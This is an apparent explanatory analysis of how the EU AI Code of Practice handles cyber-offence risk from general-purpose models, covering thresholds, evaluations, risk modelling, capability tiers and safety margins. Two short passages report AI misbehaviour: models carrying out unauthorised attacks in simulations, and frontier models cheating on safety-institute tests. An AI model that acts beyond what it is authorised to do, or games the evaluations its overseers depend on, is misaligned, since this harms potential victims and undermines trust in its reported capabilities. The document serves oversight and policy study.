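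| Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772, under DORA | Major incident | An effect on critical services, plus either malicious access that may cause data losses or at least two other thresholds, such as costs above €100,000, more than 10% of the service's clients or more than 100,000 clients affected, or an impact in two or more member states |

The NIS2 regulation covers only certain digital businesses, such as cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and search engines. It sets more specific tests for some of them. For example, a complete outage of a cloud service counts as a significant incident if it lasts more than 30 minutes, even if nobody can yet estimate its financial cost.

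These rules show that EU law can put figures on cyber harm despite its variety, and can use those figures alongside other criteria. A death counts under the NIS2 regulation whatever the financial loss, and DORA combines financial thresholds with criteria for clients, duration and geography. Legislators could have taken the same approach to AI models.

The figures would not work well in the Code. They determine when a victim must alert the authorities, which under NIS2 means sending an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. They are deliberately low because an unnecessary report takes little effort, while a missed one may leave other organisations exposed. A loss of €500,000 is serious for a small hosting company, but an ordinary extortion attack can cause it, and few people would call every such attack a systemic risk to the EU. The thresholds also cover harm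 to only one organisation, while a developer has to estimate harm to all the possible victims of its model.

The NIS2 definition of "large-scale" is more useful because it concerns the whole incident. The infected compression component, one of the two invented attacks in the previous section, affects businesses in every member state, so it would probably be large-scale under NIS2 if the effects were significant in at least two of them. The other attack, which costs a car-parts manufacturer €2 billion, might not be if the damage stays in one country and the authorities there can cope. NIS2 therefore gives much the same result as the definition of systemic risk. It doesn't help define "sophisticated", though, since a NIS2 incident can begin with a guessed password or even an accident.

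The NIS2 definition does not legally apply to the Code. It applies for the purposes of that directive, and the Code's glossary imports only the definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act. Recital (d) of the Code describes other EU laws as complementing the chapter, which supports reading them consistently but does not adopt their terms. A signatory may still use the two-country test and justify it in its Framework. Treating the test as a minimum and ignoring a devastating attack on one country's hospitals would be harder to justify, because the Code requires signatories to consider critical systems wherever they are.

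The AI Office could settle the point with guidance, since under recital (i) signatories interpret the chapter in accordance with any guidance the Office issues on the AI Act. The Office seems to have seen the need. In information included in the second draft, it noted that all providers, including those that do not sign, must apply the notion of systemic risk uniformly, so parts of the risk list might belong in its own guidelines.

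### How the entry changed from draft to draft

The first draft, from November 2024, described cyber offence as a capability and set no minimum scale. Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises it as risk related to offensive cyber capabilities, "such as security vulnerability exploitation". That description would have covered almost any model that could write working attack code.

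The second draft, which the European Commission's timeline dates to 19 December 2024, introduced most of the present first sentence. It limited the capabilities to those that "could enable large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", with the same reference to critical systems, and gave automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation and attack scaling as examples. This draft already included the clause on barriers to entry, but only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

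The third draft, of 11 March 2025, added "operational use" and removed the words "for example", so that the four techniques became the required minimum. Its glossary defined cyberattacks as unauthorised actions against computer infrastructure that compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its content, and listed phishing and ransomware among the examples. This definition was very broad, but it would at least have made clear that tricking an employee counts as a cyberattack.

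The final text of July 2025 dropped that definition and made the four techniques examples again. The clause on barriers and impact, which had covered weapons, now covered cyber offence too. These changes moved the focus from what a model can do to how much it helps an attacker. A model that writes exploits no better than free tools do has one of the capabilities listed in March but neither of the effects listed in July.

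In the March draft, a model's contribution to a weapons attack counted if it significantly lowered the barriers or increased the potential impact. The July text requires the increase in impact to be significant too, for both weapons and cyber offence. This gives companies a reason to disregard small increases, but they still have to decide what counts as small.

### What respondents asked for

In their opening statement to the third draft of the Code, which the European Commission published, the independent chairs and vice-chairs report 427 submissions to the initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says 13 independent experts developed the final version, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

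Hugging Face considered cyber offence better grounded than most of the first draft's risks because it rested on a specific account of how harm would occur. But it questioned how the risk related to anything measurable in a model, especially if the evaluator didn't know where the model would be used. It suggested a category for abuse that AI drastically scales up, such as hackers sifting through terabytes of data to find flaws and leaked passwords and exploit them automatically. That category would have settled the question about many simple attacks, since it did not depend on sophistication. Hugging Face also proposed benchmarks that measure a model's performance in legitimate and hostile uses together, but it did not propose a number of deaths or an amount of damage.

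The chairs' notes on changes to the risk list and risk tiers do not mention a proposal for a casualty or damage figure, though someone may well have made one among the hundreds of submissions in each round. According to the notes, stakeholders said that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities, an objection that would apply to such a figure. The third draft therefore asked companies to forecast when their models would gain dangerous capabilities.

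That objection is sound for forecasts. A company can test whether its model finds flaws in software, but the resulting damage also depends on who uses the model, which targets they choose and how quickly the victims react. The objection is weaker against having any figure at all, because a legislator can set a figure for how severe harm must be to matter and leave companies to judge which capabilities might lead to harm that severe.

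The second draft came closest to setting a common threshold. Its Measure 4.2 required each company to define a tier of unacceptable risk and, where possible, to place its tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The scale would have let the AI Office compare companies' limits, though it would not have required a casualty or damage figure. The chairs removed the scale in March 2025 because it contradicted the freedom to define tiers in different ways, and Measure 4.1 of the final Code does not restore it.

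## How a signatory estimates cyber risk

Without a common scale, each signatory has to judge for itself how likely a serious cyber-attack is and how much harm it would do. Measures 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.5 of the Code set out the steps, from writing scenarios to monitoring the model after release. Samwald and colleagues allow the steps to overlap and repeat, so a company may rewrite a scenario after a surprising test result.

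### Scenarios and background information

Under Measure 2.2, a signatory develops "appropriate" scenarios in which the risk might materialise, and decides how many to write and in how much detail. For cyber offence, a useful scenario names an attacker, a target, the model's contribution and the resulting damage. For example, criminal gangs might use the model to shut down the computers of hospital groups and demand a ransom. "The model helps hackers" would be too vague, because nobody could design a test for it. The choice of scenarios matters because the signatory will probably not test for or estimate a harm that none of them describes.

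Measure 3.1 then calls for information that is not tied to one model. It suggests methods such as literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. For the hospital scenario, the company would want to know how often gangs attack hospitals now, how often they succeed, how much damage each successful attack does and how much rival models already help the attackers. This information gives the company a baseline for the risk without the new model.

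Good baseline data are scarce, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found when they built risk models at the research organisation SaferAI for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can only report attacks they have noticed.

### What the tests measure

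Measure 3.2 requires the company to test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour nobody thought to look for. Appendix 3 requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario. If the scenario involves an experienced gang, the testers need the tools and computing budget such a gang would have. They also need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

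The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes results from two kinds of cyber test. Narrow tasks check specific skills at four levels of difficulty, while cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an evaluation with 95 narrow tasks. On the expert-level ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview, perhaps on a slightly different set of tasks, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better. The change over time is much larger, since no model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025.

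AISI also converts narrow-task results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, here 80%. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates that the leading models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it grows almost sixfold in a year, so a company's estimate goes out of date quickly. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. The test also has few tasks hard enough to measure these models' limits. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

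The ranges are harder. The first, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human 20 hours. An early version of Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10. The later version was also the first model to complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A company that tested only the early version would have underestimated the model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing the whole first range.

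Measure 3.2 also covers propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Testing only whether a model can complete an attack on request would not reveal this tendency.

All these scores can be too high or too low. When AISI measures time horizons, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. This makes models comparable but understates what they can do. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably keep improving with more.

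Cheating can raise a model's score if the testers don't catch it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models, from 7.8% of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A model that reaches the answer by a forbidden shortcut hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure, though the ability to find such shortcuts is also a concern in cyber security.

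### From a test score to real harm

Even an accurate score is a poor guide to harm. AISI's ranges are small networks, and the model starts with access to them. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* notes that "The Last Ones" had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. The gangs in the hospital scenario would have to get in, avoid notice, and do damage that the hospital couldn't quickly repair from its backups. AISI says its results don't show how well these capabilities would work against defended systems in the real world.

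A high score can therefore overstate the danger, but a middling score can understate it if the model is cheap to run. According to AISI figures reported by The Decoder, a 100-million-token range test costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. For $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with the first or 840 with the second. The weaker model might do more damage because an attacker can make so many more attempts, and a success rate per attempt does not reflect that.

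In his study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren calls cybersecurity a "quite mature field" of safety benchmarking. Existing benchmarks cover offensive skills, targeted phishing emails, and attacks a model runs by itself. He warns that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk. Fixed benchmarks can also miss harms nobody foresaw, and expert adversaries may find ways around them. He therefore recommends adding adversarial testing by human experts and continued monitoring after release.

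Some sceptics go further and treat high cyber scores as hype. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays their argument that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview in several cyber tests, and no catastrophe followed its release. The lack of a catastrophe is good evidence that a high score doesn't lead straight to disaster, but weak evidence that the risk is low. The six months after a launch would pass without a catastrophe about 97% of the time if the annual chance of one were 5%, and still about 89% of the time if it were 20%.

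Under Measure 3.3, the company should connect test scores to harm through risk modelling, which the glossary describes as specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. Using its scenarios, background information and test results, the company sets out the chain of events that leads from the model to the damage, and judges how much the model changes each step.

### A worked estimate

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose gangs without the model attack hospital groups in the EU 40 times a year, 10% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs €20 million. With the model, they attack 60 times a year and 15% of the attacks succeed, but each success still costs €20 million.

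| | Attacks a year | Success rate | Successful attacks | Cost of each | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 40 | 10% | 4 | €20 million | €80 million |
| With the model | 60 | 15% | 9 | €20 million | €180 million |

The model adds €100 million a year to expected harm, which more than doubles even though the number of attacks and the success rate each rise by half. No test would produce the 15% directly, so somebody has to judge what a result on a simulated network implies for a real hospital. Much of the uncertainty lies in that judgement.

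The estimate also doesn't show how likely a single €1 billion incident is. The €20 million is an average, and very different patterns of damage can have the same average. For example, if every successful attack costs exactly €20 million, no incident ever costs €1 billion.

Suppose instead that 99 in 100 successful attacks cost €10 million each, and the other one spreads through shared patient-record software and costs €1.01 billion. The average is still €20 million and the expected harm with the model is still €180 million. But the chance of at least one incident costing more than €1 billion in a year is about 8.6% with the model, up from 3.9% without it.

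Those percentages are calculated as if each attack were independent of the others. But attacks that exploit the same flaw in the same product are linked, so several may succeed at once. This increases the losses in the worst years without changing the average. If the law set a threshold of €1 billion, a company would have to estimate the chance of an incident reaching it. Under the Code, the company can stop at the €180 million estimate, or at a much vaguer one.

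### A word, a matrix or a range of figures

Measure 3.4 requires a signatory to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and to use that estimate in deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The estimate can be quantitative, qualitative or something in between, and can take the form of a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The Code gives three examples: a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical"; a verbal matrix, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high"; and a numerical matrix, "X-Y%" combined with "X-Y EUR damage".

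Although the Code sets no damage threshold, its drafters evidently thought a company could estimate damage in euros, because they included a numerical example with the amounts left as X and Y. For the hospital scenario, a company might enter a 5–15% chance of €1–2 billion in damage. It could also meet the format requirement by writing "moderate".

Even the numerical version leaves important choices to the company. The Code doesn't set a time period, and a 5% chance each year becomes about 14% over three years. Measure 3.4 also doesn't specify whether to count all the harm or only the harm the model adds. The Code refers throughout to risks "stemming from the model", which favours counting the added €100 million rather than the total of €180 million. The estimate also depends on safeguards, and the company's Model Report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers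 draw out the model's full abilities. Money is a bad measure of harm to patients, so a careful company would estimate deaths separately.

The company has less freedom over its method than its format, because Measure 3.4 also requires estimation methods that are at least state of the art. It may use the most advanced method available and still report the result as "moderate". Whether the state of the art now includes numerical models depends on how good the published models are.

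### Nine published risk models

Murray and colleagues describe their work as one of the first attempts to make this kind of estimate systematically. They model nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains the general method.

Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. This is the calculation from the hospital example, with the first two factors replacing the number of attacks. The researchers break the probability of success down further with MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that sorts what attackers do into 14 types of objective. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so a small gain at each step can produce a larger gain overall. In an attack with five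 steps, raising each step's chance of success from 80% to 90% raises the whole attack's chance from about 33% to 59%.

The researchers linked these factors to test scores using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. They asked cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, then discussed and revised their answers. A computer drew values from the ranges many times to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

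Estimating risk this way takes a lot of expert time. The team approached 43 experts, but only nine took part, and they covered just one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

With the AI available in October 2025, expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise for amateur phishing. They fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute these falls to the simulated experts' estimates, which were based on the assumption that AI tools would hinder the attackers and often had narrower ranges than the baseline data. Both falls are therefore probably due at least partly to the method. Expected losses were significantly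 higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor drove the increase across all the scenarios.

In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated ones, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The results for the other eight scenarios, which only the simulated experts estimated, may therefore be too low. The human answers had problems too, as one expert's figure for risk with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

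The models leave out several things that matter for the Code. They assume that attackers get past all of an AI model's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their defences in response, which raises the estimates. They count only economic harm, in dollars, so they don't estimate deaths separately. They also have the same weakness as the hospital example. Murray and colleagues think the damage per attack probably has a "fat tail", in which rare disasters account for much of the expected harm, and that experts find such events hard to estimate intuitively. They suggest modelling these events separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount.

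The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, so the AI Office would struggle to argue that the state of the art now requires signatories to produce a numerical estimate. It could more easily justify requiring the method's structure: a baseline, a chain of steps, and an explicit judgement about how the model changes each step. A signatory can follow this structure and still give its final answer in words.

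### False precision and hidden disagreement

The usual objection to numerical estimates is that they look more exact than they are. In the hospital example, suppose the company thinks that gangs with the model would launch 50 to 80 attacks, that 12–20% would succeed and that each success would cost €15–40 million. None of those ranges is very wide, but multiplying the low ends gives €90 million and multiplying the high ends €640 million. An executive who sees only "€180 million" may mistake it for a measurement. The tenfold disagreement between human and simulated experts suggests that real estimates are at least as uncertain.

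Describing the risk in words leaves this uncertainty in place and can hide disagreement. Two analysts may both call a billion-euro attack "unlikely" when one means 2% and the other 20%. Their report will show agreement even though one thinks the attack is ten times as likely as the other does. If they write down the figures, they will notice the difference and can look for its cause, which might be that one of them assumes most hospitals can restore their records within a day. Murray and colleagues argue for publishing numbers despite their flaws because experts can then find exactly where they disagree.

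The reply is convincing as long as the company gives ranges and explains them. The label "moderate" is at least as uncertain as a range as wide as €90–640 million, and it hides that uncertainty. Numbers are least reliable for the rare disasters that matter most, because there are few past cases to learn from. The most a company can honestly say may be that the chance is between 1% and 20%. That is still worth reporting, because it shows how little the company knows.

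### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 requires the company to keep gathering information once the model is on the market, so it can check whether the risk might have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report flaws, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. The company must also monitor the model in any of its own products that use it.

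In the hospital scenario, the company could compare its forecast of 60 attacks a year with the number hospitals report. If they report 90 and the other factors stay the same, expected harm rises from €180 million to €270 million. The company would still have to work out whether its model caused the increase, since gangs may have switched to a rival model or found that hospitals pay ransoms.

The company must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. It can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This testing could reveal a mistake in the original estimate before an attacker does.

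Monitoring can improve safeguards. After studying how attackers misuse its generally available models, Anthropic updated its classifiers, the automated filters for dangerous activity, to detect the highest-risk users. A developer can monitor misuse this way only while people use the model through its own service. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and run it privately, and the developer has to rely on indirect evidence such as malware samples and victims' reports. AISI found in July 2026 that two leading downloadable models matched the cyber performance of closed models released only four to seven months earlier.

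## How a signatory sets risk tiers and decides what is acceptable

Once a signatory has estimated a model's cyber risk, it must decide whether that risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 of the Code covers the criteria for the decision, and Measure 4.2 covers the consequences. The signatory writes the criteria itself, and the glossary doesn't define "acceptable".

### What a cyber tier must contain

The main criteria are systemic risk tiers, levels of risk that the company describes in its Framework. Samwald and colleagues require the company to define its tiers in terms of model capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached.

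For example, a company might place a model in its lower cyber tier if the model can take over a small test network unaided, and in its upper tier if it can do so against active defenders. The company meets the last condition while the model has reached only the lower tier. Once the model reaches the upper tier, the company has to add another above it.

Cyber offence always needs tiers, because a company may use other criteria only for risks outside the four named in Appendix 1.4.

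Tiers must describe capabilities, so an outcome such as "the model could cause €1 billion of damage" can't be a tier by itself. But a company may add risk estimates, the model's tendencies or other suitable metrics to the capability. For example, a tier could cover models that can take over a test network unaided and would add €1 billion a year to expected damage.

Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must describe and justify the tiers and outline the safeguards the company would need at each one. The company must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a covered model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model.

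When a model reaches a tier, the company usually needs stronger safeguards, but reaching the tier does not in itself make the risk unacceptable. Unlike the second draft, the final Code doesn't require a tier of unacceptable risk. A company can keep adding tiers as its models improve, with no set limit.

The company must also decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. If a model had a 3% chance a year of causing a disaster through each of the four named risks, and the four were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 11.5% a year. A company could find each risk tolerable but the total too high. The Code leaves the company to decide how to combine the risks.

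### Tolerable harm and dangerous capabilities

A risk threshold limits the probability or severity of harm, while a capability threshold marks a level of skill in the model. The main argument for capability thresholds is that companies can test a model's skills before release. But a skill matters here only because of the harm it could lead to, so a company needs some idea of how much harm it would tolerate before it can sensibly choose a capability threshold.

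METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for developers, based mainly on the Code. The template refers developers to a numerical risk threshold from a paper called *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The threshold allows at most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At exactly 10% a year, the chance over five years would be about 41%. The threshold doesn't specify how much damage counts, so a disabled pumping station and a national blackout would both count.

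A company can start with a risk threshold and work back to a capability. In the invented hospital example from the previous section, gangs using the model launch 60 attacks a year and each success costs €20 million. Expected harm without the model is €80 million a year. If the company would tolerate another €50 million, the total can't exceed €130 million, so no more than about 10.8% of the attacks can succeed. The company would then set its tier at the test score it thinks corresponds to that success rate.

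If the company would tolerate another €200 million, the limit on the success rate rises to about 23.3%. The company's estimate was 15%, so with the same test results the model fails under the lower tolerance and passes under the higher one. The Code regulates how the company describes the capability, but the company sets the tolerance itself.

### METR's eight-hour tier

METR published this version of its example in August 2025, a month after the Code came out, and warns that the safeguards in it may not be sufficient. The example has one cyber tier, for models that could carry out damaging cyber-attacks by themselves at a similar or lower cost than human experts. A model reaches the tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that take the median human expert eight hours.

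The eight-hour test makes the tier measurable. A company can time a group of experts on a set of challenges, take the median time for each challenge, and run the model on the same challenges many times. If the model succeeds in 11 of 20 attempts at challenges that take the experts about eight hours, it has reached the tier, at least on that sample.

The company still has a lot of discretion in how it runs the test. If it times hobbyists instead of professionals, the challenges it classes as eight-hour ones will be easier. The test also omits cost, although the description of the tier includes it. The 50% success threshold is also fairly arbitrary. A model that succeeds 20% of the time stays below the tier, but an attacker who can safely try ten times would succeed at least once about 89% of the time.

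METR associates the cyber tier with significant damage to critical infrastructure, large-scale data theft or widespread disruption. Its sample scenarios are a self-spreading worm, power cuts of more than a week across major population centres, a coordinated ransomware campaign, and the theft of military and commercial secrets. Each gives the damage or the value of what is lost as "$X billion", leaving the company to fill in the amount. The cyber tier's only figures concern how hard the hacking is and how reliably the model does it, whereas METR's tier for chemical and biological weapons refers to more than 100 deaths.

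METR itself notes that benchmark scores do not map clearly to real-world harm, so a company using this tier would have to explain why stronger safeguards should start at eight hours rather than four or sixteen.

The tier also leaves out help to novices, because it measures only what the model can do by itself. A model that fails halfway through an eight-hour attack could still coach a student through one by explaining each error message. It would stay below METR's tier while significantly lowering the barriers to entry, which is one of the two effects in the Code's description of cyber offence. A tier for novices could rest on a trial in which 100 untrained people attempt a set of attacks with the model and 100 attempt them without it. If 30 succeeded with the model and 5 without it, the difference would be a measure of uplift. METR acknowledged the gap when it revised the example in November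 2025, noting that a company might need separate tiers for help to novices and experts.

Models have almost certainly passed the eight-hour tier since then. Claude Mythos Preview got a perfect score on the UK institute's six tasks of eight hours or more, which is a small sample but far above 50%. Measure 4.1 requires a tier that the model hasn't reached, so a company with a model this capable needs a higher one.

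The November revision already contained a higher tier, for a model that can solve challenges taking the median expert 40 hours, again with 50% reliability. Its safeguards are much stricter:

| | Eight-hour tier | 40-hour tier |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the weights | Security against sophisticated state-level attackers and against the model copying itself out; advance notice to government cyber agencies |
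| Before internal use | No cyber-specific safeguards listed | Full capabilities only for highly vetted teams; isolated test environments; logging of all use |
| Before release | Identity checks for advanced cyber functions; monitoring and bans; training the model to refuse; filters | Background checks; real-time monitoring; usage limits that prevent sustained campaigns; a presumption against publishing the weights |

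It is harder to tell whether any model has reached the 40-hour tier. The UK institute's simulated corporate network would take a human about 20 hours, so completing it does not show that a model has reached that tier. Measuring the higher tier also takes a lot of expert time, since timing ten experts on ten challenges of 40 hours each would take 4,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. As models improve, companies will find it harder to define tiers that are both high enough and measurable.

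### The safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires a company to apply its criteria with a safety margin. The margin must account for possible changes in the model, the limits of the tests and the chance that safeguards fail. For example, a model may improve after the assessment, testers may not draw out everything it can do, and users may get around its filters. The Code also mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments.

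Suppose a company uses METR's eight-hour tier, and in its own tests its new model solves five-hour challenges half the time. Outside testers got the company's earlier models to solve challenges 30% longer than its own tests had suggested they could. Applying the same correction to the new model gives 6.5 hours. If the company expects better tools to add another 25% while the model is on the market, the figure rises to just over eight hours. The company should then treat the model as having reached the tier.

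The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no minimum. If the company expected tools to add only 10%, the figure would be 7.15 hours and the model would stay below the tier. The Model Report must give details of the margin, so the AI Office can at least see and question such an assumption. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold. If a company can't find a qualified independent evaluator, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

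### The decision to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop a model, put it on the market or use it only if the signatory has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The rule covers use inside the company, so a signatory can't let its own engineers go on using a model whose risks it hasn't found acceptable, even if it keeps the model off the market.

If the risk is unacceptable, or the company can foresee that it soon will be, the company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again before proceeding. In the hospital example, it might limit the model's hacking functions to vetted security firms and test whether gangs could still get access to those functions. If the newly estimated risk is acceptable, the company can go ahead.

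The company can repeat this cycle as often as it likes, and the Code sets no point at which it must abandon the model. For an openly released model, the decision before release is effectively final, because the company can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

A signatory must state in its Framework whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed and, if so, by what process. It may answer that outsiders have no influence.

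A company might also argue that its model is acceptable because attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model. A marginal-risk clause in the company's rules allows this argument by counting only the risk that its model adds. In July 2026 the AI Office said that such clauses can apply only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. This limit seems right, since otherwise one careless company could lower the standard for all the others.

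### Comparison with a safe reference model

Appendix 2 lets a company compare a new model with an older "safe reference model" and treat the new one as "similarly safe or safer". The company must still decide under Measure 4.1 whether the new model's risks are acceptable, but for the risk in question it needn't arrange the outside testing that the Code otherwise requires before and after release.

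A model can qualify as a reference if it has been through the full assessment, with acceptable risks and a Model Report at the AI Office, or if it was on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. In both cases the company must also know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. An older model can therefore count as safe even if nobody has assessed it under the Code.

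The new model must pass three tests:

- The company foresees no materially different risk scenario.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, and nothing else the company has reason to believe, points to a material increase in risk.

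A new flagship is unlikely to pass these tests for cyber offence, because leading models have been improving quickly. A smaller version of an existing model has a better chance. If the flagship solves 60 of 100 hacking challenges and the smaller version solves 41, the scores don't rule out the comparison. But if the smaller version costs a fiftieth as much to run, it could enable mass attacks that were too expensive with the flagship. That would be a materially different scenario, so the company couldn't use the comparison.

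Any mistake about the reference model carries over to the model compared with it. If researchers find that the older model was dangerous, it can no longer serve as a reference, and the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### Forecasts of the next tier

Measure 1.1 also requires a company to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR's template has blanks for the dates by which the company thinks there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of exceeding that tier.

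A company can roughly forecast how long its models will take to move from METR's eight-hour tier to the 40-hour tier. The step is a fivefold increase, or about 2.3 doublings. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the UK estimate, the step takes about 11 months. It takes seven months if the doubling time is three months, and about 16 if it is seven. The UK estimate is for 80% reliability rather than 50%, so this is only an illustration. If the stronger security for the 40-hour tier took a year to build, a company that started when its model reached eight hours would finish about a month late on the 11-month forecast.

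The Code allows companies to draw on forecasts they produce together. The Signatory Taskforce is where signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code. At its third meeting, in March 2026, participants considered combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view, according to CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A pooled forecast would depend less on any one company's plans and blind spots, and would make it easier to spot a company that expected much slower progress than its rivals.

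But companies that define their own tiers are forecasting different events. If one expects to pass its next tier in six months and another in 20 months, the first may be progressing faster or may have set a lower tier. To combine their estimates, they would need to forecast the same event, such as a model first solving 40-hour challenges half the time. Pooling would restore a little of the common scale that the drafters removed in March 2025.

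The Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered monitoring after release and copyright. CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could support risk assessments. This is somewhat relevant to forecasts, because the Code requires companies to use their best efforts to collect information for forecasts through monitoring after release. Pooling remains optional under the Code.

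### The attacker with €1 million

The chapter contains figures, but none for casualties or damage. For example, a Model Report must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and a company must normally update the report every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market.

The glossary's budget of up to €1 million for a ten-person attack team is the figure that looks most like a harm threshold, but it helps define an attacker that companies must protect their models against. Measure 6.1 requires a company to set a Security Goal that names this team, hostile insiders, and any other attackers the company expects given its models' current and future capabilities. A company with a very capable model may therefore have to plan for attacks by states too. Models less capable than one that anybody can download are exempt.

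The budget is a poor predictor of the damage, since a gang might spend €200,000 to steal a model and cause €5 billion of damage with it, or spend the full €1 million and fail. The budget still matters for cyber offence because a company that finds the risk acceptable only because it blocks dangerous requests is also relying on keeping the weights from thieves, who could run the model without its filters.

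### Tiers set too high

The most serious objection to letting companies set their own tiers is that a company could try to meet the conditions in Measure 4.1 with a tier that changes nothing. For example, a company whose model can solve 20-hour challenges could set its only cyber tier at 500 hours. The tier describes a capability, it is measurable in principle, and the model hasn't reached it, so the company would claim that it needs no extra safeguards.

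Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes the objection more broadly, arguing that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions it has little power over and can't easily compare, partly because they rest on providers' own criteria. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' safety choices, such as a 500-hour tier, visible without dictating them.

The drafters gave providers this freedom deliberately. According to Lexis+, in the March 2025 draft they removed key performance indicators to give providers more room and asked them to define their own criteria for acceptable risk. But the final text limits this freedom in several ways.

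Tiers must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A 500-hour tier would not be suitable if the model could already help gangs shut down hospitals.

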